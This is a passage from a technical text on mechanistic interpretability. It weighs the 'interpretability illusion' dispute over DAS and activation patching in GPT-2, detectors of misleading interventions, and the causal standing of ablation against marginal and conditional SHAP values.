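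Makelov and colleagues ran their main experiment on the John-and-Mary task in GPT-2 small. In the known circuit, four heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and the name mover heads in later layers use this signal to copy the other name. The MLP block in layer 8 lies between them, and the earlier analysis found that it contributed little. The researchers used DAS to find a direction in this block's hidden activations along which swapping values between prompts would make the wrong name more likely than the right one. They did the same in the residual stream after layer 8, then tested both directions on prompts with new names and new sentence templates.

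The block has 3,072 hidden activations, which an output matrix reduces to 768 numbers, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions are in the matrix's null space. To see whether an effect relied on them, the researchers removed the null-space part of each direction. They measured the percentage of the usual logit difference between the right and wrong names that each exchange removed. At 100%, the two names have equal logits on average, and above that the wrong name has the higher average logit.

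| What they exchanged | Logit difference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP, direction without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP, all hidden activations | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream, learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream, direction without its null-space part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream, all activations | 123.6% | 54.8% |

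Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on a component that cannot affect the output by itself. Swapping all of the block's activations slightly favoured the correct name, so the block doesn't seem to pass on the position signal in a normal run. The same comparisons supported the residual-stream direction. Every part of the residual stream can affect some later layer, so for the first comparison the researchers used the part that doesn't affect the queries of the three main name-mover heads.

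Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices and still found a direction, with an even stronger effect. So such a direction can evidently exist even when the MLP has learned nothing about names.

The same pattern appeared in GPT2-XL with facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. Swapping an MLP activation's component along one direction could make the model give another landmark's city, but the effect disappeared without the direction's null-space part or when the entire activation was swapped.

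They connect this to ROME, a method that edits a fact by making a small change to one MLP block's output matrix. In layers 20 to 35, they could closely imitate ROME's edits by intervening along one direction, but the imitation almost completely failed without that direction's null-space part. This may explain why ROME can edit a fact in layers that don't appear to store it. Using a dormant pathway is fine if the goal is only to change the answer, but a successful edit doesn't show that the fact was stored in the edited layer.

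Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in any MLP block that lies between two components communicating through the residual stream. The block receives the signal as part of its input, so its activations will usually vary with the signal, including within the null space of its output matrix. That matrix can also write in any direction of the residual stream, including the one the later component reads. This is a good argument that these conditions are common, but the experiments cover only two tasks.

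### Is it an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, agree that the geometry is common but reject the label "illusion". They argue that natural activations vary in many directions, and that there is no reason for all of this variation to avoid the null space of later weights. In their view, if swapping activations along a partly null direction changes the output, researchers have learned something about the network's latent causal structure.

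They also argue that the null-space test rejects genuine explanations. In the copying network, removing the null-space part of $h_3$ leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Exchanging along this remainder produces 1.8 instead of 5 and retains only 20% of the original effect, even though Makelov and colleagues themselves treat $h_3$ as the correct direction.

The 20% depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. The exchange formula requires a direction of length 1, and if we rescale the remainder to that length, the output is 5 and the whole effect returns. Wu and colleagues mention this rescaling in a footnote but say that it would make the loss larger. Still, correcting the calculation doesn't rescue the test, as the spurious direction shows:

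| Direction exchanged (from 5 into 1) | Output, whole direction | Null part removed | Null part removed, then rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_3$ | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| Halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$ | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

Both directions pass the test with rescaling, but without it the genuine direction does worse than the spurious one. This network outputs a single number, so only one direction lies outside the null space, and both remainders point along it. The MLP block in GPT-2 outputs 768 numbers, so the test can better distinguish between directions. But the stronger evidence in GPT-2 is the −8% from exchanging all the activations, which doesn't depend on splitting a direction into parts.

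Makelov and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation for that result, which is that the block might contain two subspaces that carry the signal but cancel each other out. Grant and colleagues give an example in which the output is $h_1 - h_2 + \tfrac12(h_3 + h_4)$ and $h_1$ always equals $h_2$. Copying only $h_2$ from [3, 3, −1, −1] into [1, 1, 1, 1] changes the output from 1 to −1, which matches the source's output. Copying $h_1$ and $h_2$ together leaves the output at 1. Both groups think such cancellation is unlikely to be common in real models. Even if it occurred here, the block as a whole would not be passing the signal on.

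Wu and colleagues regard flipping 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything. In their own replication, the best MLP direction flipped about 4% of answers and the best residual-stream direction about 70%. They add that a percentage of the logit difference can be misleading, since lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half of the difference without changing the answer. That example starts near even odds, whereas GPT-2 normally favours the right name by about 33 to 1. Removing 46.7% of the average logit difference would leave odds of roughly 6 to 1. This is a substantial effect for one component, and Makelov and colleagues note that several components in this circuit contribute to the same signal. Whether a researcher reported or discarded the direction could therefore depend on whether they measured logits or counted flipped answers.

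In the factual-recall experiment many answers did flip, but Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that this shows only that some direction can make the model return the source's answer, and that such a direction probably wouldn't work for other facts. The criticism is fair, since the directions weren't tested on new facts. The MLP direction in the name task did work on new prompts, but it rarely changed the answer. It is still not known how often a direction is spurious when it both works on new inputs and often changes the answer.

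Part of the dispute is about which claim the exchange is meant to support. In the copying network, the patched state (3, 2, 1) differs from the natural state (5, 0, 5) by (−2, 2, −4), and the output weights cancel this difference exactly. By the null-space definition, the difference is harmless to the claim that the exchange makes the network output 5, but it is harmful to the claim that the network normally keeps the number in the exchanged direction, because $h_2$ now supplies 4 of the output's 5 and normally supplies nothing.

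Atticus Geiger, who signed the reply, also co-authored the conference version of the original paper, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024), which kept "illusion" in its title. Both sides accept that in the copying network the distinction depends partly on the choice of axes, since rotating the hidden state can make the spurious direction an ordinary coordinate. Makelov and colleagues reply that doing the same in GPT-2 would require mixing the MLP's activations with the residual stream. Claims about circuits concern particular heads and MLP blocks, so a description that merges these components cannot support the claim that the layer 8 MLP carries the position signal.

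## Can misleading interventions be detected?

The most obvious test is to measure how far an altered activation is from natural ones and distrust the experiment if the distance is large. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) describes a software library that includes such a test for reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training.

### Distance from natural activations

The library first runs the model on ordinary inputs and records the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of each component's activations. After a patch, it computes the Mahalanobis distance of the patched activation $a$:

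$$D = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (a-\mu)}.$$

$D$ is a distance in standard deviations, so a change counts for more in a direction where natural activations hardly vary. The library flags a patch if $D$ exceeds 2 and then classifies it by its effect on the difference between the model's scores for a good and a bad answer. A flagged patch counts as harmless if it changes this difference by less than 10%, and as pernicious if its effect is larger. For a difference of 6 points, the threshold is 0.6 points. The library also reports a reliability score, which is the share of components without a pernicious patch, and warns the user if the score is below 0.7.

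A threshold of 2 makes sense for a single number but not for a long vector. Over natural activations, the average of $D^2$ equals the number of dimensions. One reward model Nadaf studied has 4,096 dimensions, so a typical natural activation has a distance of about 64. Taken literally, the rule would flag nearly every activation, natural or not, and the classification would depend on effect size alone. Researchers patch components to find the ones with large effects, so their most important findings would count as pernicious. Nadaf calls the check a partial mitigation and reports no test of it.

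Choosing a better threshold would not be enough, because a patch that works through a hidden pathway can move the state just as far from the natural states as one that works through a normal pathway. In a small network that Grant and colleagues built by hand, a mean-difference patch flips B1 through a hidden pathway and B2 through a normal one, yet both patched states lie about 0.87 from the nearest natural state and exactly 0.5 from the line between the two natural A states.

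Grant and colleagues also propose a procedure, Algorithm 1, that accounts for the network's response. It uses local principal component analysis (local PCA) to fit a flat surface through the natural activations nearest to the patched one. It then takes the part of the patched activation that lies off this surface and adds it to other natural activations. If the output never changes by more than a chosen tolerance, the departure from the surface counts as harmless.

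In the same network, adding this extra part changes the scores of natural states by up to 0.5 for B1 and 0.25 for B2. Algorithm 1 therefore classifies both patches as harmful at any tolerance below 0.25. The algorithm tests the effect of adding the extra part to other states, and that effect may not show how the patched state produced its answer. Grant and colleagues warn that the procedure is only approximate.

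### Adding hidden pathways to real models

To test a detector properly, researchers need interventions that they already know to be misleading or not. In a trained network, nobody knows which interventions succeed for the right reason. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, therefore added their own hidden pathways to four pretrained language models: GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B.

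The experiments used two tasks. In the gender task, the model continues a prompt such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". In the agreement task, it continues a prompt such as "The keys near the cabinet" with "are" or "is". Each intervention changes the residual stream at one layer and one token, using information from a prompt with the opposite answer. The intervention succeeds if the model then prefers that opposite answer.

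An added pathway consists of units that read the residual stream at a later layer. Each unit activates only if the stream goes further in some direction than it does on any natural prompt in the benchmark, so the model's answers to those prompts stay the same. An intervention can activate the units, however, and half of them mostly push towards the answer that the intervention is meant to produce.

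Liu and Chen label a successful intervention by repeating it with the added pathways switched off. If the model no longer gives the new answer, the intervention was a wrong-mechanism success. Some versions of the pathways push single neurons outside their normal range, either by using new neurons or by driving existing ones too hard. The hardest version, the "in-range" pathways, spreads the signal over 128 existing neurons and keeps each one within its normal range, so only the combination is unnatural.

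The experiments covered 928 configurations of model, task, location, pathway and random seed, with about 1.4 million interventions in total. The interventions included whole-activation replacement, mean-difference patching, DAS, and exaggerated versions of the last two.

### Why distance does worse than chance

Liu and Chen rate each detector by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine one. If a detector scores two wrong-mechanism successes 5 and 2, and two genuine successes 4 and 1, the wrong-mechanism success has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect detector gets 1, guessing gets 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the detector tends to give genuine successes the higher scores.

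On the gender task, the distance to the nearest natural activation and the local-PCA distance had AUROCs between 0.21 and 0.46, depending on the model and the type of pathway. Interventions that worked through an added pathway were usually closer to natural activations than genuine successes. Liu and Chen suggest that the pathways let a small, ordinary-looking change alter the decision, while genuine successes often require a larger one.

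Reversing the scores wouldn't give a reliable detector. On the agreement task, the same distances scored 0.20 to 0.26 in Qwen2.5-7B but 0.54 to 0.62 in Pythia-6.9B, so reversing them would help in one model and hurt in the other. Across all models and tasks, Mahalanobis distance ranged from 0.28 to 0.82, and Algorithm 1 from 0.23 to 0.87. The effect-size rule in *reward-lens* wouldn't help either. Every successful intervention reverses the model's preference, which changes the logit difference by more than 100% of its original value, so every one would exceed the rule's 10% limit.

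Distance is more informative when failed interventions are included. Liu and Chen also tried to identify the interventions in which the pathways supplied more than half of the final logit difference, whether or not the answer changed. Nearest-neighbour distance scored between 0.53 and 0.84 on this test. But researchers mostly draw conclusions from successful interventions, where distance is least useful.

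Distance measures can also raise many false alarms. In a small synthetic network, Liu and Chen set each detector's threshold low enough to catch 90% of the pernicious cases. At those thresholds, three distance measures also flagged between 93% and nearly 100% of the changes that later layers ignored, while Algorithm 1 flagged only 4%.

### Limiting later neurons to their natural ranges

Liu and Chen's own test, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), examines what happens after the intervention. Its main version has four steps.

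1. Run the model on natural prompts and group the runs by answer. For each answer, record the range of every later MLP neuron at the final token, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% of values at each end.
2. Run the model with the intervention and note its answer.
3. Repeat the run with the same intervention, but limit every later neuron to its natural range for that answer. Do this layer by layer, so that each layer receives the limited outputs of the layers before it.
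4. Measure how much of the model's preference for the answer disappears.

If $m$ is the logit difference in favour of the answer, $m_{\text{limited}}$ is the difference in the repeated run, and $m_{\text{natural}}$ is the median size of the difference on natural prompts, the score is

$$\text{HPC} = \frac{\max(0,\ m - m_{\text{limited}})}{m_{\text{natural}}}.$$

For example, an intervention might make "she" lead "he" by 4, and limiting the neurons might reduce that lead to 1. If a typical natural lead is 3, the score is $(4-1)/3 = 1$, which means the unnatural activity added as much to the lead as a natural prompt usually produces. The test needs no labels, and a change that has no effect on later layers gets a score of zero.

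This test separates the two patches in Grant and colleagues' small network. In natural A states, $u_1$ is at most 0.25, $u_2$ is at most 0.5, and $u_3$ is always 0. Limiting the neurons to these ranges sets $u_3$ to 0 for the patched B1. Its score then falls from 0.5 to 0, so the network no longer outputs A. The patched B2 does not change, because all three of its neurons are already within these ranges.

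The test can miss combinations of values that never occur naturally. In the same network, no natural state activates $u_1$ and $u_2$ together. If an intervention set $u_1$ to 0.25 and $u_2$ to 0.5, each value would be natural on its own, so the test would not detect the problem.

Liu and Chen's results follow this pattern. In the table, "visible" pathways are those that push individual neurons out of their ranges. The last column gives results for a variant that first moves each later layer's activations onto a flat surface fitted through the 30 nearest natural activations with the same answer, then limits the neurons.

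| Model and task | Distance, all pathways | Range test, visible | Range test, in-range | With projection, in-range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, gender | 0.35–0.46 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2, agreement | 0.37–0.47 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B, gender | 0.25–0.38 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B, agreement | 0.47–0.54 | 0.88–0.93 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B, gender | 0.34–0.44 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
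| Pythia-6.9B, agreement | 0.54–0.62 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, gender | 0.21–0.32 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, agreement | 0.20–0.26 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

The range test scored 0.82 to 1.00 on visible pathways, but it was built to find this kind of activity. A new neuron has a natural range of zero, so limiting it to that range switches it off, and Liu and Chen produced the correct labels in almost the same way. They therefore treat these results as a sanity check and consider the in-range pathways the real test. On those pathways, the range test was unreliable, and the projection helped in the larger models except on Qwen2.5-7B's gender task.

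The range test's advantage over distance comes partly from looking at later layers and partly from the rerun. Liu and Chen also measured how unusual the later activations were without limiting them. For visible pathways, this measure scored between 0.57 and 0.94, generally below the range test. Activations can be unusual without affecting the answer, and only a rerun shows how much the answer depends on them.

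The range test makes mistakes even when the pathways are visible, probably because it measures how much support disappears, while the label depends on whether the answer changes. Suppose one intervention produces a lead of 10, with 4 from an added pathway. Without the pathway, the lead is still 6, so the intervention is a genuine success. A second intervention produces a lead of 1, with 2 from the pathway, so removing the pathway changes the answer. The genuine success still gets the higher score because it loses more support.

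Individual results were also unstable. When Liu and Chen reran one GPT-2 configuration on a different graphics processor, wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 of 1,024 successes to 66 of 853, and the range test's AUROC dropped from 0.86 to 0.76. They attribute this to small numerical differences that affect DAS training, and they rely on averages over many configurations.

### How often DAS finds the added pathways

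DAS searches for a direction that changes the answer, whether or not that direction works through the model's normal mechanism. Liu and Chen tested which route it would find by training it on models that already contained the added pathways. They also trained a restricted version that could not use the 32 directions in which natural activations vary most, or the direction that DAS had found in the original model. If the genuine signal lies in the excluded directions, any success of the restricted version must come from somewhere else.

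In the following table, a success counts as pathway-driven if the pathways supplied more than half of the logit difference. The ranges cover the three types of visible pathway.

| Model | Pathway-driven share of DAS successes, gender | Same share, agreement | Success rate of restricted DAS, gender | Pathway-driven share of restricted successes, gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 90–95% | 0.2–7% | 12–26% | 100% |
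| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 17–26% | 16–20% | 76–89% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 46–47% | 14–18% | 92–98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 47–76% | 8–10% | nearly 100% |

On the gender task, DAS almost always used the added pathway. In GPT-2, it succeeded on about 90% of examples, which would normally look like strong evidence that it had found where the model stores gender. It used the added pathways less on the agreement task, where Liu and Chen describe the natural signal as strong. When the added pathways were in-range, DAS used them in only 6% to 25% of its successes on the gender task. DAS apparently uses whichever pathway is easiest, so its success rate doesn't show which one it has found.

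Restricted DAS is a controlled version of the problem that Makelov, Lange and Nanda described. But its results depend on whether the excluded directions contain the natural signal. On the agreement task in the Pythia models, only 20% to 51% of restricted successes relied mainly on visible pathways, probably because the natural signal extends beyond the 32 excluded directions.

Exaggerating an intervention can also activate a hidden pathway. Liu and Chen took directions that DAS had learned before they added any pathways, and scaled the exchange by a random factor between 0.2 and 4. When they then added visible pathways, these supplied most of the logit difference in 31% to 77% of the gender successes. DAS couldn't have learned to exploit pathways that didn't exist during its training, so the larger exchanges probably pushed the residual stream past the units' thresholds.

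These percentages don't estimate how often DAS misleads researchers in practice, because Liu and Chen made the pathways strong. Pushing the residual stream one natural standard deviation past a visible unit's threshold changes the logit difference by about 3, and on some benchmark prompts the model's original lead was only slightly above 1. Pathways this strong may be rare in other models.

### Models without added pathways

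Liu and Chen then applied the range test to the original models. They counted a successful intervention as relying on out-of-range activity if its HPC score was above 1, meaning that this activity supplied more than a typical natural lead. They also added the John-and-Mary task for three of the models.

At most 0.8% of successes met this criterion in any model and task for full replacement, mean-difference patching, DAS, and DAS mixed with random natural directions. Restricted DAS gave similar results in GPT-2 and Pythia. In Pythia-6.9B, restricted DAS still succeeded on 24% to 33% of examples when only the main direction of variation and the original DAS direction were excluded, but none of the 2,232 successes had a score above 1. This result fits well with Wu and colleagues' view that the genuine signal may occupy many directions, so a search that avoids a few of them can still find it.

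Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. On the agreement task, 49 of 154 restricted-DAS successes (32%) scored above 1 when the search excluded one main direction, and 47 of 155 (30%) did when it excluded four. On the gender task, the shares were 14% and 12%. All of these cases came from interventions on the final token at layer 20. In these cases, normally active neurons had left their usual range, so the cases don't appear to involve Makelov and colleagues' dormant directions.

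Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because, without an added pathway, there is no correct label to check them against. One reason for caution is self-repair, in which later components can respond differently when one set of neurons is limited. The lost support may partly reflect that change. The cases are also unusual, since restricted DAS succeeded on only about 6% of agreement examples in this model. A researcher would have reason to distrust such an intervention before using it as evidence, but could infer little about ordinary patching from the 30%.

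The low figure for standard interventions also depends on what the test can detect. To measure this, Liu and Chen applied the same criterion to interventions known to have succeeded through the wrong mechanism in the models with added pathways. It detected 80% to 94% of those that used visible pathways but at most 2.6% of those that used in-range pathways.

The result of 0.8% or less is good evidence that standard interventions on these tasks rarely depend on single neurons leaving their ranges, but it provides almost no evidence about unnatural combinations of in-range activations. If one in ten successes relied on in-range pathways like the ones Liu and Chen added, the test would flag only about 0.26% of all successes even at its best detection rate of 2.6%. That is well below the 0.8% they observed.

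The test also covers only MLP neurons at the final token, so it can miss a pathway that runs through attention heads or other positions. In the two largest models, it checks only every second one of the later layers. Liu and Chen measured the natural ranges on the same kinds of prompts they used for the interventions. More varied text would probably give wider ranges, and some activity that now counts as unnatural might then fall within them.

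This evidence all comes from a single preprint and concerns only replacing or shifting the residual stream at one token. Liu and Chen did not test zero or mean ablation of heads, neurons or layers. Their detector may work less well for those methods, because it measures unnatural support for the model's answer, whereas ablation often does harm by removing support. In the earlier example of a head that always adds 100, zeroing the head makes a later neuron output 0 on every text. That value is within the neuron's natural range, so the range test would leave it unchanged.

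## Does intervening causally escape the objection?

A defender of ablation can admit that it creates unnatural states and still deny that this matters. Ablation is an experiment on the network itself, so its results don't rest on correlations in the data.

### The case that it does

Some methods only observe a network. For example, a researcher can train a small classifier, or probe, to predict from an attention head's output whether the subject of a sentence is plural. If the probe succeeds, the output must vary with plurality, but later layers may ignore this variation. To test whether it affects the model's answer, the researcher can overwrite the head's output and see whether the answer changes. The input, the weights and the earlier activations stay the same, so only the overwritten value can have caused a change. The researcher can thus compare the same network on the same input with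 and without the intervention. Medical researchers need large randomised trials to approximate this comparison, because they can't give one patient both the drug and the placebo at the same moment.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says that probing finds correlations, while activation patching supports "definitive causal claims". Grant and colleagues point out that even researchers who find features by correlational methods often use interventions as the final test of whether those features matter.

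Defenders of causal intervention also respond to the complaint about unnatural states. They argue that the same weights process overwritten and natural activations, so the altered run shows how the real mechanism responds, however strange the state is.

Ablation does measure a real effect, but this gives it an advantage over SHAP only if SHAP does not measure a causal effect.

### Marginal sampling is also an intervention

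Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that SHAP with marginal sampling is causal in the same sense. They use the do-operator, Judea Pearl's notation for setting a variable's value instead of observing it.

Suppose an analyst wants the loan model's average score for 36 years of employment. One option is to average over the applicants who really have 36 years, written $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_{\text{emp}} = 36]$. Most of them are in their fifties or older, so the result also reflects the effect of age. The other option is to enter 36 in the employment field of every applicant's record, leave the other fields alone and average the scores. This is $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_{\text{emp}} = 36)]$, and it isolates the effect of the employment field. For any set $S$ of features,

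$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\text{rest}})\big],$$

where the remaining features keep their natural joint distribution. The right-hand side is the value function of marginal SHAP. Lundberg and Lee had offered it as an approximation to the conditional version, but Janzing and colleagues think it was the right quantity from the start.

Janzing and colleagues distinguish a person's real characteristics from the numbers entered into the program, so they can make causal claims about the program without knowing how employment, age and income affect each other. Nobody can gain 30 years of employment without ageing, but an analyst can change the number for employment and leave the one for age as it was. That is enough to find out how the program responds to its inputs, though it won't tell an applicant what would happen after a few more years in work. Sarpong and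 Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, write that most attribution methods compute associations, which become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose. But they also describe the marginal version as a hard intervention, so the two papers differ mainly in which causal question they address.

The same argument applies to activations, which are inputs to the rest of the network. Resample ablation replaces activations in the same way that marginal sampling replaces a model's inputs, and both are do-interventions. If being an intervention is enough to justify ablation, it also justifies SHAP's use of a 30-year-old applicant with 36 years of employment. If such impossible applicants can discredit a SHAP attribution, a researcher needs some reason beyond causal status to trust an ablation score.

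### The dispute over marginal and conditional values

Researchers have disagreed since 2019 about whether SHAP should use marginal sampling. That year, Aas, Jullum and Løland proposed sampling missing features conditionally on the features that stay, to keep the samples in-distribution. Their method draws the missing features from a Gaussian distribution, a Gaussian copula, or the observed data.

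Janzing and colleagues cite this proposal as a mistaken improvement, because conditional sampling can give credit to a feature that the model doesn't use. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives a formula for a simple case. Suppose a model outputs $\beta_2 x_2$ and ignores $x_1$, and both features have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$. The conditional Shapley value of the ignored feature is

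$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{\rho}{2}\,\beta_2 x_1.$$

If $\rho$ is 0.8 and $\beta_2$, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are all 1, the ignored feature gets 0.4 and the feature the model uses gets 0.6.

In one numerical comparison of the two versions, Janzing and colleagues chose four features at random from a dataset of smartphone motion recordings and fitted a linear model that predicted one from the other three, repeating this 1,000 times. They took a feature's true contribution to be its coefficient times its distance from the average, and concluded that marginal sampling was the better choice. But for a linear model, that quantity is the marginal Shapley value by definition. The experiment shows how far conditional values depart from marginal ones, but isn't independent evidence about which are right.

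Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on the purpose. An applicant refused a loan wants to know what the bank's model responds to, so the explanation should be true to the model. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, replaced up to ten of them with their averages in that order, and recorded the predicted log odds of default. The odds fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This result was partly guaranteed, because setting a feature to its average in such a model changes the log odds by exactly the marginal Shapley value. Still, it illustrates that an applicant gains nothing by changing a feature the model ignores.

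For a biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response, by contrast, the explanation should be true to the data, since the model is only a means of finding the genes. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a Lasso model, a linear regression that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal values did, because they also assigned credit to dropped genes. Marginal values worked about as well when computed for Elastic Net, a regression that spreads its weights over correlated genes. Elastic Net took seconds to fit, while preparing the conditional values had taken six hours.

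Conditional values can also expose proxies. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths among 25,535 people from four features that did not include body mass index. When they added body mass index to the explanation, it received credit because it was correlated with the model's features. If the omitted feature were a protected characteristic, an auditor could take such credit as a warning that the model was using it indirectly.

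*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) calls the choice a catch-22 and shows that conditional values can change when someone adds a redundant column. Suppose a model outputs $AB$, where $A$ and $B$ are independent and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. When both are 1, each gets an attribution of 3/8. If the explanation also includes $C$, an exact copy of $B$, then $A$ gets 5/12 while $B$ and $C$ get 1/6 each. $A$ now appears two and a half times as important as $B$, though the model's output is the same for every real input.

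Marginal values don't change in this example if the model ignores $C$, but they depend on what the model does outside its training data. Kumar and colleagues imagine a dataset in which one column is always the product of two others. Marginal sampling breaks this rule almost every time it replaces one of the three, and the model wasn't trained on such rows. Kumar and colleagues conclude that intervening on part of an input is inherently misleading.

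Rozenfeld defends marginal values and rejects conditional ones altogether. With two features, the conditional Shapley values are the average of two causal accounts, one in which the first feature causes the second and one in which the second causes the first. Rozenfeld objects that this treats a correlation as evidence of causal links that may not exist. The objection is sound if someone reads the attributions as causal effects, but it doesn't apply if an auditor only wants to know what a feature reveals about the output.

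Rozenfeld also considers the trouble with unusual inputs practical rather than fundamental, because it comes from sparse data or from a model that extrapolates badly. That seems too optimistic when a combination of features is impossible. One of Rozenfeld's examples is a person under 16 with a driving licence, and collecting more records won't produce one. The output for such a person can still be a true fact about the model, but it may not help explain the model's decisions about real people.

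Researchers who ablate components usually want to know how a particular network works, so the best argument for conditional values, that they are true to the data, is weak here. But being true to the model isn't enough either, because a result can meet that standard while describing only how the network responds to an off-manifold state.

### Two heads that always agree

A small calculation shows what an analyst gives up by insisting on natural states. Recall the two features that always match (both 0 or both 1, equally often), so that the models $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_1x_2$ agree on all real data. To explain the output at (1,1) with conditional sampling, we need four values:

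$$v(\emptyset) = \tfrac12, \qquad v(\{1\}) = v(\{2\}) = v(\{1,2\}) = f(1,1) = 1.$$

Knowing either feature is as good as knowing both, so the first feature's Shapley value is

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\big[v(\{1\}) - v(\emptyset)\big] + \tfrac12\big[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\big] = \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \cdot 0 = \tfrac14,$$

and $\phi_2$ is 1/4 by the same calculation. The outputs $f(1,0)$ and $f(0,1)$ never appear, so all three models get (1/4, 1/4). Janzing and colleagues work through the model $x_1$ and object to the 1/4 that goes to the unused $x_2$. Marginal sampling, in contrast, gives the three models different attributions.

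The same thing happens with two attention heads that always agree. Suppose the heads output $h_1$ and $h_2$, each either 0 or 1, and the later layers compute $h_1$, $h_2$ or $h_1h_2$. On an input where both heads output 1, a researcher replaces one head's output with its output on a donor input. Conditional sampling means accepting only donors on which the other head also outputs 1. The replacement is then always 1, so nothing changes. The table gives the average drop in the network's output.

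| Later layers compute | Head 1, random donor | Head 2, random donor | Either head, matched donor | Both heads, one shared donor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| $h_2$ | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| $h_1h_2$ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

Using matched or shared donors keeps the network in natural states, but it can't distinguish the three networks. It can show that the pair of heads matters, but not which head the later layers read. Showing that requires a state in which the heads disagree, which never occurs naturally. A test therefore sometimes has to leave the manifold to be informative, and Kumar and colleagues go too far in calling all off-manifold interventions misleading.

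Two heads in a trained network will usually disagree on some inputs. A researcher can then look for prompts that produce the disagreement and may not need to create an unnatural state. The problem is hardest when the heads agree on all or nearly all inputs, because then there are few or no natural cases of disagreement to learn from.

### When the disagreement starts something new

A state in which the heads disagree can also trigger computation that never normally runs. Suppose the later layers compute

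$$y = h_1 + \text{ReLU}(h_2 - h_1) - \text{ReLU}(h_1 - h_2),$$

where the two ReLU terms are neurons that compare the heads. On natural inputs the heads agree, so both neurons output 0 and the direct connection from head 1 supplies the entire answer.

| State $(h_1, h_2)$ | Direct connection | First neuron | Second neuron | Output | Output with both neurons held at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
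| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The output equals $h_2$ in both natural and unnatural states, so replacing head 1 never changes it, while replacing head 2 does. Resample ablation therefore attributes the whole effect to head 2. This describes the function exactly, but on natural inputs the signal travels from head 1, and deleting both neurons, which form a hidden pathway, would not change any output.

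Holding the two neurons at their natural value of 0 during the ablation reverses the result, as the last column shows. Liu and Chen's range test relies on the same idea, and its results suggest that cases this extreme, with single neurons outside their natural ranges, may be uncommon.

SHAP cannot detect this problem because its attributions satisfy implementation invariance, which means that two models with the same output for every input get the same attributions. The network above and one that copies $h_2$ compute the same function of the two heads, although they work differently inside, so SHAP gives them the same attributions.

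Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, describe the general difficulty as a confusion between validation and identification. Validation asks what changed when a researcher intervened, and identification asks why that change points to one mechanism and not another. For activation patching, they list three assumptions that a researcher needs for identification:

- the components under test account for all the causal pathways
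- the patch doesn't activate dormant parallel circuits
- the measured behaviour reflects the property of interest

In the two-neuron example, the ablation measures its effect perfectly, but the second assumption is false.

Lin and Liu checked ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section devoted to such assumptions. Eight of the papers fully or partly treated a validation measure as support for a causal claim. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and only one person coded them, so the figures don't estimate how common the practice is. In a second check of 30 papers, two coders again found no such section. They worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could have missed a discussion in the main text.

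### Three claims that ablation might support

Whether an unnatural state matters depends on what the researcher claims. The claim may be about what the network would output in some state, what it does on natural inputs, or what would happen if someone permanently removed a part.

| Ablation | Output in a given state | Role on natural inputs | Permanent removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Good evidence for states with a zero there | Weak evidence, unless zero is an ordinary value there | Good evidence if someone deletes the part |
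| Mean | Good evidence for states with the average there | Weak evidence, unless the average is an ordinary value there | Good evidence if a constant takes the part's place |
| Resample | Good evidence for the donors used | Often the best evidence of the three, if later activity stays normal | Little evidence, since a deployed model has no donor |

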